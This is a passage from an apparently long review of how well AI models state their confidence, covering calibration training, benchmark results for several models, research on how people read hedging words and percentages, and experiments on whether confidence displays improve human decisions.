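| None beyond the released model | 59% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 45% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 66% | 0.81 | 0.17 | 44% | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Extra stage, then RLCR | 67% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 46% | 0.71 | 0.18 |
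| Extra stage, then *Rewarding Doubt* | 68% | 0.87 | 0.14 | 46% | 0.74 | 0.19 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy in mathematics but left calibration and discrimination there almost unchanged, and it made both slightly worse on the other questions. This fits the view that right-or-wrong grading fails to teach a model about its own reliability, but gives less support to the stronger view that such grading does great damage. Adding the confidence term cut ECE by more than half in mathematics without reducing accuracy.

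Wang and colleagues added the extra stage because the reward alone was not enough: reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces. Before any such training, the three open-weight models they examined stated a few high values nearly all the time, and gave confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of responses. The researchers prove that the adjustment for any one value is at most its frequency times the gap in average reward between the best and worst values. If a value appears in 1 percent of answers, the adjustment is at most a hundredth of that gap, so a model that nearly always states 95 learns very slowly to state 40. The problem was still visible after RLCR training, when accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

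The extra stage shows the model a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. For each training question, the researchers collect 50 answers from the model and compute its success rate. Each answer then gets a confidence target halfway between that rate and its own result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem 40 percent of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The targets separate right answers from wrong ones but still average 0.4, the model's success rate on the problem. The training set contains the same number of answers for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all of these answers, but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

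The scale used to state confidence also matters. With RLCR alone, a version limited to "low", "medium" or "high" reached an AUROC of 0.74 in mathematics, compared with 0.82 for percentages. With only three levels, many right and wrong answers get the same stated confidence.

The gains were smaller outside mathematics. Even the best row has an AUROC of 0.74, about the same as that of the true grades on the ten claims, and its confidence is still off by 19 points on average. So training on one kind of question only partly carries over to others, and a developer would presumably need training questions that resemble what users ask.

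### How well current models do

Most of what is known about the confidence of large commercial models comes from asking them to state it as a percentage. ConfidenceBench contains 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories: spatial puzzles, calculations that leave no room for rounding errors, particular words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on the full set three times.

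Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest (best) Brier score, narrowly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidences covered the whole range, and the share of right answers rose steadily with confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst model, almost always stated a confidence either near 25 or between 80 and 100, and its answers were hardly more likely to be right when the number was higher.

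The Brier score alone obscures a difference between the two leading models, because it depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the stated confidence. One can adjust for accuracy by comparing each model's score with the score it would have got by stating its overall accuracy every time. The improvement over that baseline, shown in the last column, equals resolution minus reliability in Murphy's partition.

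| | Right | Brier score | Same accuracy, constant confidence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence contributed about twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and the volunteer's contributed the most. But the human result comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question. The accuracies ffrench-Constant and colleagues give for the volunteer in the four categories also average 66 percent rather than 70.5, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The mix of questions probably makes everyone look better, because a respondent can gain a good deal of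 discrimination just by recognising which questions are unanswerable and writing "25" beside them.

Within a generation, the larger model from each company had the better Brier score. Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard. At high effort it was 0.121, which differs from the standard score by less than the variation between runs. Size was a less dependable guide in the open-weight models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. The larger model of each pair had better-calibrated token probabilities, but the larger Qwen3 model did slightly worse than the smaller one when asked for percentages.

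In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88 percent and their accuracy 79 percent. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, and all but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. Psychologists found the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in people in the 1970s. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so the average overconfidence in any study partly reflects how hard its questions were.

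The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the subject. Given a person's sex and current age, the model must guess their age at death and state the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. On average, models were overconfident about guessing within one year, stating 34 percent when the real figure was 10, and underconfident about guessing within 20 years, stating 81 percent when the real figure was 92. The five models built to reason at length before answering did much better than the other six. The correlation between their stated and real probabilities averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the rest, and their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.04, compared with 0.15. They also rounded less, stating a multiple of 5 percent in 61 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for the others.

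LifeEval is a favourable setting, because the wording shows how hard each question is and the models may have seen the life tables in training. The difficulty is harder to see in the document questions that Sánchez used in September 2026. Each of the 41 questions requires the model to link two to five pieces of information, for example to find which version of an investment mandate applied on a given date and whether it allowed a purchase. The models could search the files with software tools and had to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Sánchez ran each question three times with only the relevant files present and three times with those files among many irrelevant ones.

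With only the relevant files, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Its average confidence was 98.5, but it was right 83 percent of the time. With irrelevant files included, it gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence in the same range, and 81 percent of those were right. In that run, it used up its search allowance on 25 questions and had to answer anyway, getting only 11 right. At least 20 of those 25 answers had a confidence of 90 or more, since only five answers in the whole run fell below 90.

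Claude Fable 5 spread its stated confidence more widely, with 37 of 118 answers below 90 in the harder condition. The results for all six models in that condition show how much this spread matters. The AUROC here treats answers in the same confidence band (below 60, 60 to 79, 80 to 89, 90 to 100) as tied.

| Model | Answers at 90–100 | Right among those | AUROC from the four bands |
|---|---|---|---|
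| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 81% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 80% | 0.66 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82% | 78% | 0.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 89% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62% | 93% | 0.85 |

The three models that put fewer answers in the top confidence band were more reliable within it, and their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. In this condition, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 had better separation than Fable 5, which Sánchez presents as the best of the six on this measure. The ranking is uncertain because each model made only about 20 to 40 errors, many of them on the same questions.

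The hard-easy effect appears again in an easier test in the same paper, on reading values from charts. Fable 5 stated 89 percent confidence on average and was right 97 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98 percent and was also right 97 percent of the time. Its usual stated confidence was therefore accurate on the charts but about 17 points too high on the documents. A user who had learned to trust it on the charts would have had no warning that it was too high on the documents.

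### Telling a 75 from a 25

In practice, marks are rarely as far apart as those on the ten claims. The six models in the harder document test gave 723 answers with a numerical confidence, and only 64 of those numbers were below 80. The totals for each band across models are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average stated | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 25 | 36% | 4% |
| 60–79 | 39 | 71% | 41% |
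| 80–89 | 95 | 85% | 64% |
| 90–100 | 564 | 96% | 85% |

Answers marked in the sixties and seventies were right far more often than those marked lower, so a user choosing between the two has good reason to prefer the higher-marked answer. But the stated confidence is too high throughout. If the 41 percent accuracy holds for answers marked "75", a user who gains 1 from a right answer and loses 2 from a wrong one, and who takes the mark at face value, will use those answers and lose an average of about 0.77 on each.

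These rates may be somewhat too low. Sánchez checked the program that graded the answers and found that it had rejected some correct ones because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Two of the 41 questions were also defective. In the original scoring, 72 percent of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, compared with about 50 percent in a provisional re-scoring. The lower bands contain so few answers that a few corrections could change their rates by many points.

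A low number also means different things in different tests. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that models which wrote "25" on unknowable questions were right more often than that. A blind guess at the name of a bond issuer is almost never right, and in the document test only one of the 25 answers marked below 60 was correct. When these models answer open questions, a low mark is best read as a sign that the answer is probably wrong, and a mark in the seventies as no better than even odds until a record on similar questions shows otherwise. Marks above 90 are the most common, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave them to 96 of its 97 right answers and 22 of its 26 wrong ones.

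## How people interpret confidence numbers and hedging words

Even a well-calibrated estimate can lose its value if the reader misinterprets it. A system that puts a claim at 75 percent may write "probably", "I think" or "75%", and the reader has to work out how likely the system considers the claim. Intelligence analysts had trouble with this step long before chatbots existed.

### Probability words

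In March 1951, a United States intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who had helped approve the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

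Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meanings of hedging words. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but decided that analysts' evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and kept five levels.

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
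| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor ruled out, but whose odds nobody could estimate. This let readers distinguish an estimate of 50 percent from the absence of an estimate. Adding "serious" blurred that distinction, so Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" without a modifier.

The scheme did not catch on. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that it gave language false precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Synonyms also kept multiplying, and Kent was not quite consistent. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", which was 30 percent in the table, but told readers that it meant about one chance in four. Wark reported a survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* that found general agreement on "probable" and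 a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms.

Later research found similar variation outside intelligence work. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. Readers also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. They give "possible" a higher probability when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common.

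The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research, adopted a fixed vocabulary for describing probabilities. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood it as intended. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability its authors meant, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group of 65 saw only the sentences, while another group of 67 could open the IPCC's table of meanings at any time.

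| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Range fits the meaning: no table | With table | Range wholly outside it: no table | With table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 3% | 6% | 32% | 27% |
| Likely | above 66% | 8% | 16% | 19% | 13% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 9% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 5% | 8% | 51% | 52% |

The test for a fit is strict, since someone who placed "likely" between 60 and 80 percent would fail it. But about half the readers placed "very unlikely" entirely above 10 percent, even with the definition one click away. Double negatives in three of the six sentences with negative terms could have confused people, but they are probably not the main explanation, because the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

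When a best estimate missed the official range, it was always too close to 50 percent. Most people also reversed the order of some terms, such as by giving a "likely" event a higher probability than a "very likely" one. A uniform pull towards 50 percent would damage only calibration, and writers could compensate with stronger words. But reversals damage discrimination, and because readers differ, a word strong enough for one will mislead another.

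Readers who discount strong words could partly offset the overconfidence of language models, but the same habit would do harm when estimates are low. In Sánchez's document test, even the lowest estimates were much too high. If the models had put those estimates into words, readers who moved them closer to 50 percent would have ended up even further from the truth.

Two more groups in the 2009 experiment saw a numerical range beside each term, a format the researchers recommend. In a later study, participants around the world saw the IPCC's sentences either with a separate table or with the range in the text, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu (2016) calls the change highly beneficial. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where one of the researchers worked, adding the range to the text doubled the share of interpretations that matched the guidelines for the most extreme words.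 If that share started as low as it was in Illinois, most interpretations would still fall outside the range after doubling.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that organisations' lists of probability terms differ greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them. An AI company that wanted a standard vocabulary therefore could not simply adopt an existing list.

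### What readers infer from an explanation

Chatbots often answer and explain without saying how confident they are. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well 301 people could judge such answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. These models are now old, but the experiments also tested how people judge an answer from its wording, and the way people do this may not change with each new model.

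The researchers took the model's confidence from its token probabilities on the multiple-choice questions and from P(True) on the trivia questions. To measure human confidence, they showed each participant 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not its confidence figures, and asked for the probability that each answer was right.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models normally wrote. The gap in quality between their estimates and the model's has two parts, calibration and discrimination. In a second experiment, the other 179 people read explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The rows for matched wording below use only the cases from that experiment in which the phrase agreed with the model's confidence.

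| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE: model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: readers, usual explanation | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC: model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC: readers, usual explanation | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

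With the usual explanations, readers' estimates were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The token probabilities contained much more information about which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed little of it. The researchers could not confirm that people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject did any better.

The calibration figures need more caution because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model had low confidence, to get a mix of easy and hard ones. GPT-4o correctly answered 63 percent of the trivia questions they selected, compared with 85 percent of the 5,000 from which they chose. Readers who based their expectations on ordinary use would therefore look overconfident in this experiment. The selection matters less for GPT-3.5, which scored 55 percent on the selected questions and 63 percent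 overall, and hardly at all for PaLM 2, which scored 50 and 51 percent. It also cannot explain why readers were so poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

Explanation length was one of the cues that misled readers. The second experiment also varied how much explanation followed the opening phrase. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words in the long version and 34 in the short one, and a third version gave only the answer and the phrase. Readers' confidence rose with length for all three models, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not. The average AUROC, a measure of that ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare phrase, with moderate evidence that the two were equally informative. Adding reasons to a chatbot's guess will probably make it more convincing without helping readers judge it.

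The opening phrase strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". But the researchers had assigned the phrases without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they later selected only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65 percent or less, and "sure" when it was above 75 percent.

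On this estimate, matched wording closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM 2 and half for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, readers ended up better calibrated than the model's own figure, which was too low on trivia. These are best-case results, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that scored best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, readers' AUROC was 0.694 with the best cut-offs but averaged 0.649 across all those tried, which closes a little over a third of the gap. However, the participants had seen a mixture of honest and misleading phrases, and people who used a consistently honest system might learn to rely on its wording more.

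Matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They were better at recognising a doubtful answer but usually did not know the right one.

### Hedges, languages and speed

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 participants answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the search engine hedged in the first person, participants were less confident in it and less likely to agree with its answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, note that these reactions depended heavily on phrasing. An impersonal hedge such as "it is not clear" may therefore not have the same effect as "I'm not sure".

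People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. Ulmer and colleagues describe hedging as a form of politeness, more common when the speaker addresses someone of higher status. A reader may therefore treat a chatbot's "I think" as good manners and ignore it.

How people interpret hedging words differs between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with examples that prompted them to express certainty or doubt. Native speakers then sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong. Even with only three categories, agreement between speakers was at most moderate, and in Mandarin it was only fair. They agreed well on which expressions were weak and disagreed mostly about whether others were moderate or strong.

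In Japanese, 59 percent of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak, whereas in English at least nine in ten were moderate or strong. Researchers gave bilingual people difficult geography questions and the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. The same people were more likely to rely on a reply despite a hedge in Japanese than despite its English counterpart, which cancelled the protection that the extra hedging would have given against wrong answers. A developer who translates an English hedge literally may therefore give Japanese readers a weaker warning than intended.

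Rathi and colleagues, citing earlier research and their own results, add that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers that express strong certainty. People therefore trust an unmarked guess at least as much as one the system calls certain.

People also infer confidence from behaviour when they have no wording to go on. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had participants watch people or AI systems make decisions and say how confident each seemed. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports that participants attributed more confidence to those who answered quickly or seemed to answer easily, even when this was unjustified. Without figures for the size of the effect, it is hard to say how much it matters in practice. A chatbot's speed can depend on how busy its servers are, so the confidence users infer from it may have nothing to do with the answer.

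### What people take "AI confidence" to mean

When an AI system states its confidence as a number, readers don't have to guess how probable "likely" is, but Warren and colleagues found that a more basic question remains open. In March 2025 they interviewed eight American users of AI tools, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a medical chatbot that displayed its confidence in various ways.

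In interviews with eight young people, some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but the interviews show that even regular users can hold several at once. Most participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because they seemed more exact, although some said a percentage meant little without an explanation of how the system calculated it.

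The same researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Seventy-nine percent thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42 percent for entertainment and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among their least common ways of checking an answer. They were more likely to search online or look at the sources it had provided. Chatbots did not routinely offer confidence ratings, so the survey may reflect what people were used to as much as what they would find useful.

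In an experiment that followed, 5,151 American users each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had no indicator, and some had only source icons. The rest showed high or low confidence through a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence accompanying the source icons. The low-confidence sentence for the plant question warned that few sources gave the same instructions.

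Participants who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low one, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Across the four formats, the average rating for low-confidence answers was still on the accurate side of the scale, although anyone who took "30%" as the chance that the answer was right should have thought it probably wrong. The researchers found no sign that the effect of high or low confidence depended on the format. Percentages were popular in the interviews but produced the least initial trust in the chatbot, slightly less than labels or source icons.

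These hedges had far less effect than those Steyvers and colleagues used, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Here, for instance, the sentences were impersonal, and each participant saw only one answer, so nobody could compare a hedged answer with a confident one. Participants also gave only their impressions and had no decision to make, so the results cannot show whether a displayed score improves decisions.

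The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked participants again how much they would trust the chatbot. The type of indicator no longer made a statistically significant difference, while trust differed greatly between right and wrong answers, by almost two standard deviations. This is reasonable for judging that one answer, since a confidence estimate adds nothing once the truth is known. It is less reasonable for judging the chatbot's future answers, because a system that marks its errors "30%" is more useful than one that marks them "85%". But participants had seen only one answer, which is very weak evidence about calibration.

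Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 points after low confidence. Warren and colleagues connect this to people judging confident errors more harshly, and suggest that designers should err on the side of caution. Part of the difference may be that high confidence had raised expectations, so trust had further to fall. Deliberately low figures would also be miscalibrated, and users who act only on high confidence would then reject answers worth using.

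### What a number leaves open

Numbers are also open to interpretation. Ulmer and colleagues note that people usually read round figures as approximations, so "50 percent" can stand for 47, whereas "52 percent" suggests precision the model may not have. Readers who are uncomfortable with numbers may misinterpret both kinds of figure. Still, "75 percent" cannot mean 20 percent to one reader and 80 percent to another, as "serious possibility" did to members of Kent's board.

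Whether a system expresses confidence in words or numbers, readers still need to know what it is measuring, which can matter more than the exact value. Suppose a system writes "75 percent" under an answer that contains ten claims. If this is the probability that the whole answer is free of errors, and the claims are equally reliable and independent of one another, each claim is about 97 percent likely to be true. If 75 percent is instead the probability for each claim, the chance that all ten are true is less than 6 percent. A user who acts only on claims that are at least 90 percent likely to be true could use any of them in the first case and none in the second. If the figure is the share of the text that matches a cited source, it does not give the probability that the text is true, because the source could be wrong.

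Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what a score represents and how the system arrived at it. Designers could write, for example, that about three in four answers marked "75 percent" are right, and name the kind of question for which this holds. The IPCC experiments suggest putting the explanation beside the number, since readers made little use of a separate table. Warren and colleagues' experiment could not show whether an explanation would help, because the "Learn more" text under their confidence labels was part of a static picture.

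## Whether people decide better when they are shown confidence

Warren and colleagues showed people chatbot screenshots but gave them no decisions to make. A test of whether confidence scores improve decisions has to give people a task, a system's answer and some reason to do the task well. It can then measure whether people rely on the system more when its confidence is high and less when it is low. It can also measure whether they make more correct decisions, which does not follow from adjusting their reliance in this way.

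### Better reliance without better answers

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and, for each fact, how many in ten people who shared it earned that much. They made their own prediction, then chose between it and a machine-learning model's prediction. They earned 5 cents if their final answer was right and lost 2 cents if it was wrong. Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

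The confidence scores were well calibrated, and the 40 test cases were split equally among five confidence bands between 50 and 100 percent. Participants who did not see the scores chose the model's answer about equally often in every band. Those who saw them chose it much more often when confidence was above 80 percent, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60. The same pattern held for participants who had not yet seen the model's prediction when they decided whether to hand it a case. But showing the scores did not make the final answers more accurate.

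Participants alone were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent. The model was more accurate in every confidence band, though by less where its confidence was low. So someone who saw a low score and relied on their own judgement instead usually replaced the model's answer with one slightly less likely to be right. When confidence was high, people mostly agreed with the model already, so trusting it more changed few answers.

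Confidence scores may not help a person who struggles with the same questions as the system. Suppose a system answers 90 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones correctly, shows exactly those figures as its confidence, and receives equal numbers of each kind. Anna answers 80 percent of the easy questions and 55 percent of the hard ones correctly, so she does best by always taking the system's answer, which gives her 75 percent with or without scores. A low score gives her good reason to doubt an answer, but she has no better one to replace it. Ben answers 70 percent of the easy questions and 75 percent of the hard ones correctly. If the scores are his only way to tell the two kinds apart, they let him take the system's answer on the easy questions and use his own on the hard ones, which gives him 82.5 percent.

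Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by hiding marital status, the most useful fact, from it and telling those participants so. This made no significant difference. The advantage was slight, because the restricted model was still right on 83 percent of ordinary cases, compared with 84 percent for the full model. Each of the eight combinations of conditions also had only nine participants, too few to detect a modest improvement.

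More recent experiments with harder tasks gave a similar result. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 100 people to work out the missing panel in picture puzzles. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI system was right on six out of ten. People working alone got 24.6 percent right, while those who saw the system's answer got 53.5 to 60.5 percent, depending on what else they saw. The group that saw a probability for every option did best, but its lead over the other groups with AI help was not statistically significant.

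Participants did not use all the useful information in the probabilities. The researchers applied a mechanical rule to that same group's answers, accepting the system's answer if its first choice was far enough ahead of its second and otherwise keeping the participant's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. They devised the rule afterwards, so it might do less well on new data.

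In a second test, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5. The system was again right on 60 percent of the questions.

| Shown with the system's answer | Accepted its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
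| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more of the system's errors but rejected more of its right answers, and these effects roughly cancelled out. They would have done better by accepting every answer. With 20 people in each group, small differences in this table are weak evidence, but the advantage of the model's explanations was large and statistically significant.

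That seems to contradict Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The type of question may explain the difference. A logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, so an explanation can lead the reader to the right answer even when the system has missed it. An explanation of a trivia answer is harder to check for a reader who doesn't already know the fact. On the picture puzzles, where the explanations described visual patterns in words, people who read them corrected only 16 percent of the system's errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help.

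### Deciding whether to salt the roads

The most favourable evidence comes from weather forecasting. At the University of Washington, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked participants to act as a manager at a road maintenance company. The manager reads a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decides whether to pay for salting the roads. If the roads freeze unsalted, the company pays a penalty larger than the cost of salting. Some participants saw only the temperature, while others also saw the forecast's uncertainty, for example as a probability of freezing.

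Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) describe three experiments of this kind in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. Participants who saw uncertainty estimates were more likely to take worthwhile precautions and to skip unnecessary ones than participants who saw only the temperature. Some participants got advice on whether to salt but no probability, like the flag in the four-claim example, and this did not improve their decisions. Participants who got both the advice and the uncertainty estimate made the best decisions.

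Showing the probability of freezing helps because nights with the same forecast low can have different risks. Someone who sees only "34°F" has to treat a night with a 30 percent chance of freezing like one with a 5 percent chance. A manager who also sees the probability can salt only when the risk exceeds the threshold for acting.

This manager can respond sensibly to a doubtful forecast without knowing more about the weather than the forecaster does, because salting is safe whatever happens. In the census task, the only alternative to the model's answer was the participant's own, which was usually worse. Confidence scores are therefore likely to be most useful to people who can respond to doubt with a safe action, such as checking a claim or leaving it out.

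Participants in the road-salting experiments also trusted forecasts with large errors less than forecasts with small ones, and took protective action less often. Uncertainty estimates reduced this effect. In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) had already suggested a reason: a forecast may seem more correct if the outcome falls within the range it gave. If the temperature drops to 31°F, a forecast of 34°F looks plainly wrong, but less so if it included a 30 percent chance of freezing.

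Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a later experiment on false alarms, where the advice is to salt but no freeze follows. In it, 354 psychology students played the road manager while the researchers varied how many false alarms they experienced. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms had no significant effect on compliance or decision quality.

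LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, extended the work to other decisions about weather and climate. The results consistently favoured uncertainty estimates, though the best way to express them varied with the situation. He also notes that unqualified warnings often fail. When Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, 40 percent of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed, despite a warning of "certain death".

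These are laboratory games, and many of the players were students working for course credit and a chance of prize money. The game set the penalty for each mistake in advance, and players soon learned whether the roads had frozen. Chatbot users often lack these advantages. The probabilities were also dependable, which can't be assumed of a language model's.

### When the numbers are wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond when an AI system's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw the system's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 70 percent of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was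 60 percent in one group, 70 in another and 80 in the third.

After ten practice photographs, the researchers asked participants whether the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29 percent of those with the underconfident system and 26 percent of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, and most of the others thought it was well calibrated. Doing better would have been hard, because participants had no feedback during practice and could judge the system only by how often it agreed with them. Even with feedback, the difference between 70 percent accuracy and 80 percent confidence is only one answer in ten.

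Participants then judged 30 more photographs. Those with the overconfident system accepted more of its wrong answers than those with the calibrated one, and Li and colleagues' measure of this overreliance was 41 percent, compared with 28 percent for the calibrated system. Their measure of underreliance was 83 percent with the underconfident system and 73 percent with the calibrated one. Both errors reduced how much people gained from the system's help.

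In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers this time told participants before the practice round whether the system was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned after each practice photograph whether their answer was right, and at the end they learned how accurate they and the system had been.

| System's average confidence (accuracy 70%) | Identified the bias: no warning | With warning and feedback | Accuracy gained from advice: no warning | With warning and feedback |
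|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | no bias | no bias | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Most people now knew about the bias, but the advice helped them hardly any more than before. With the overconfident system, overreliance fell from 41 to 32 percent, while underreliance rose from 73 to 80 percent. Participants had lost trust in the system's answers as well as its confidence scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. Li and colleagues compare this to how people react to an arrogant coworker.

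The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of an overconfident system claimed 90 percent confidence but was right 70 percent of the time, a gap of 20 points, whereas the real gap was 10. Someone who used the example as a guide would have corrected too much. A warning that a score is "too high" also leaves each reader to decide how much to correct it, which a developer could avoid by recalibrating the scores.

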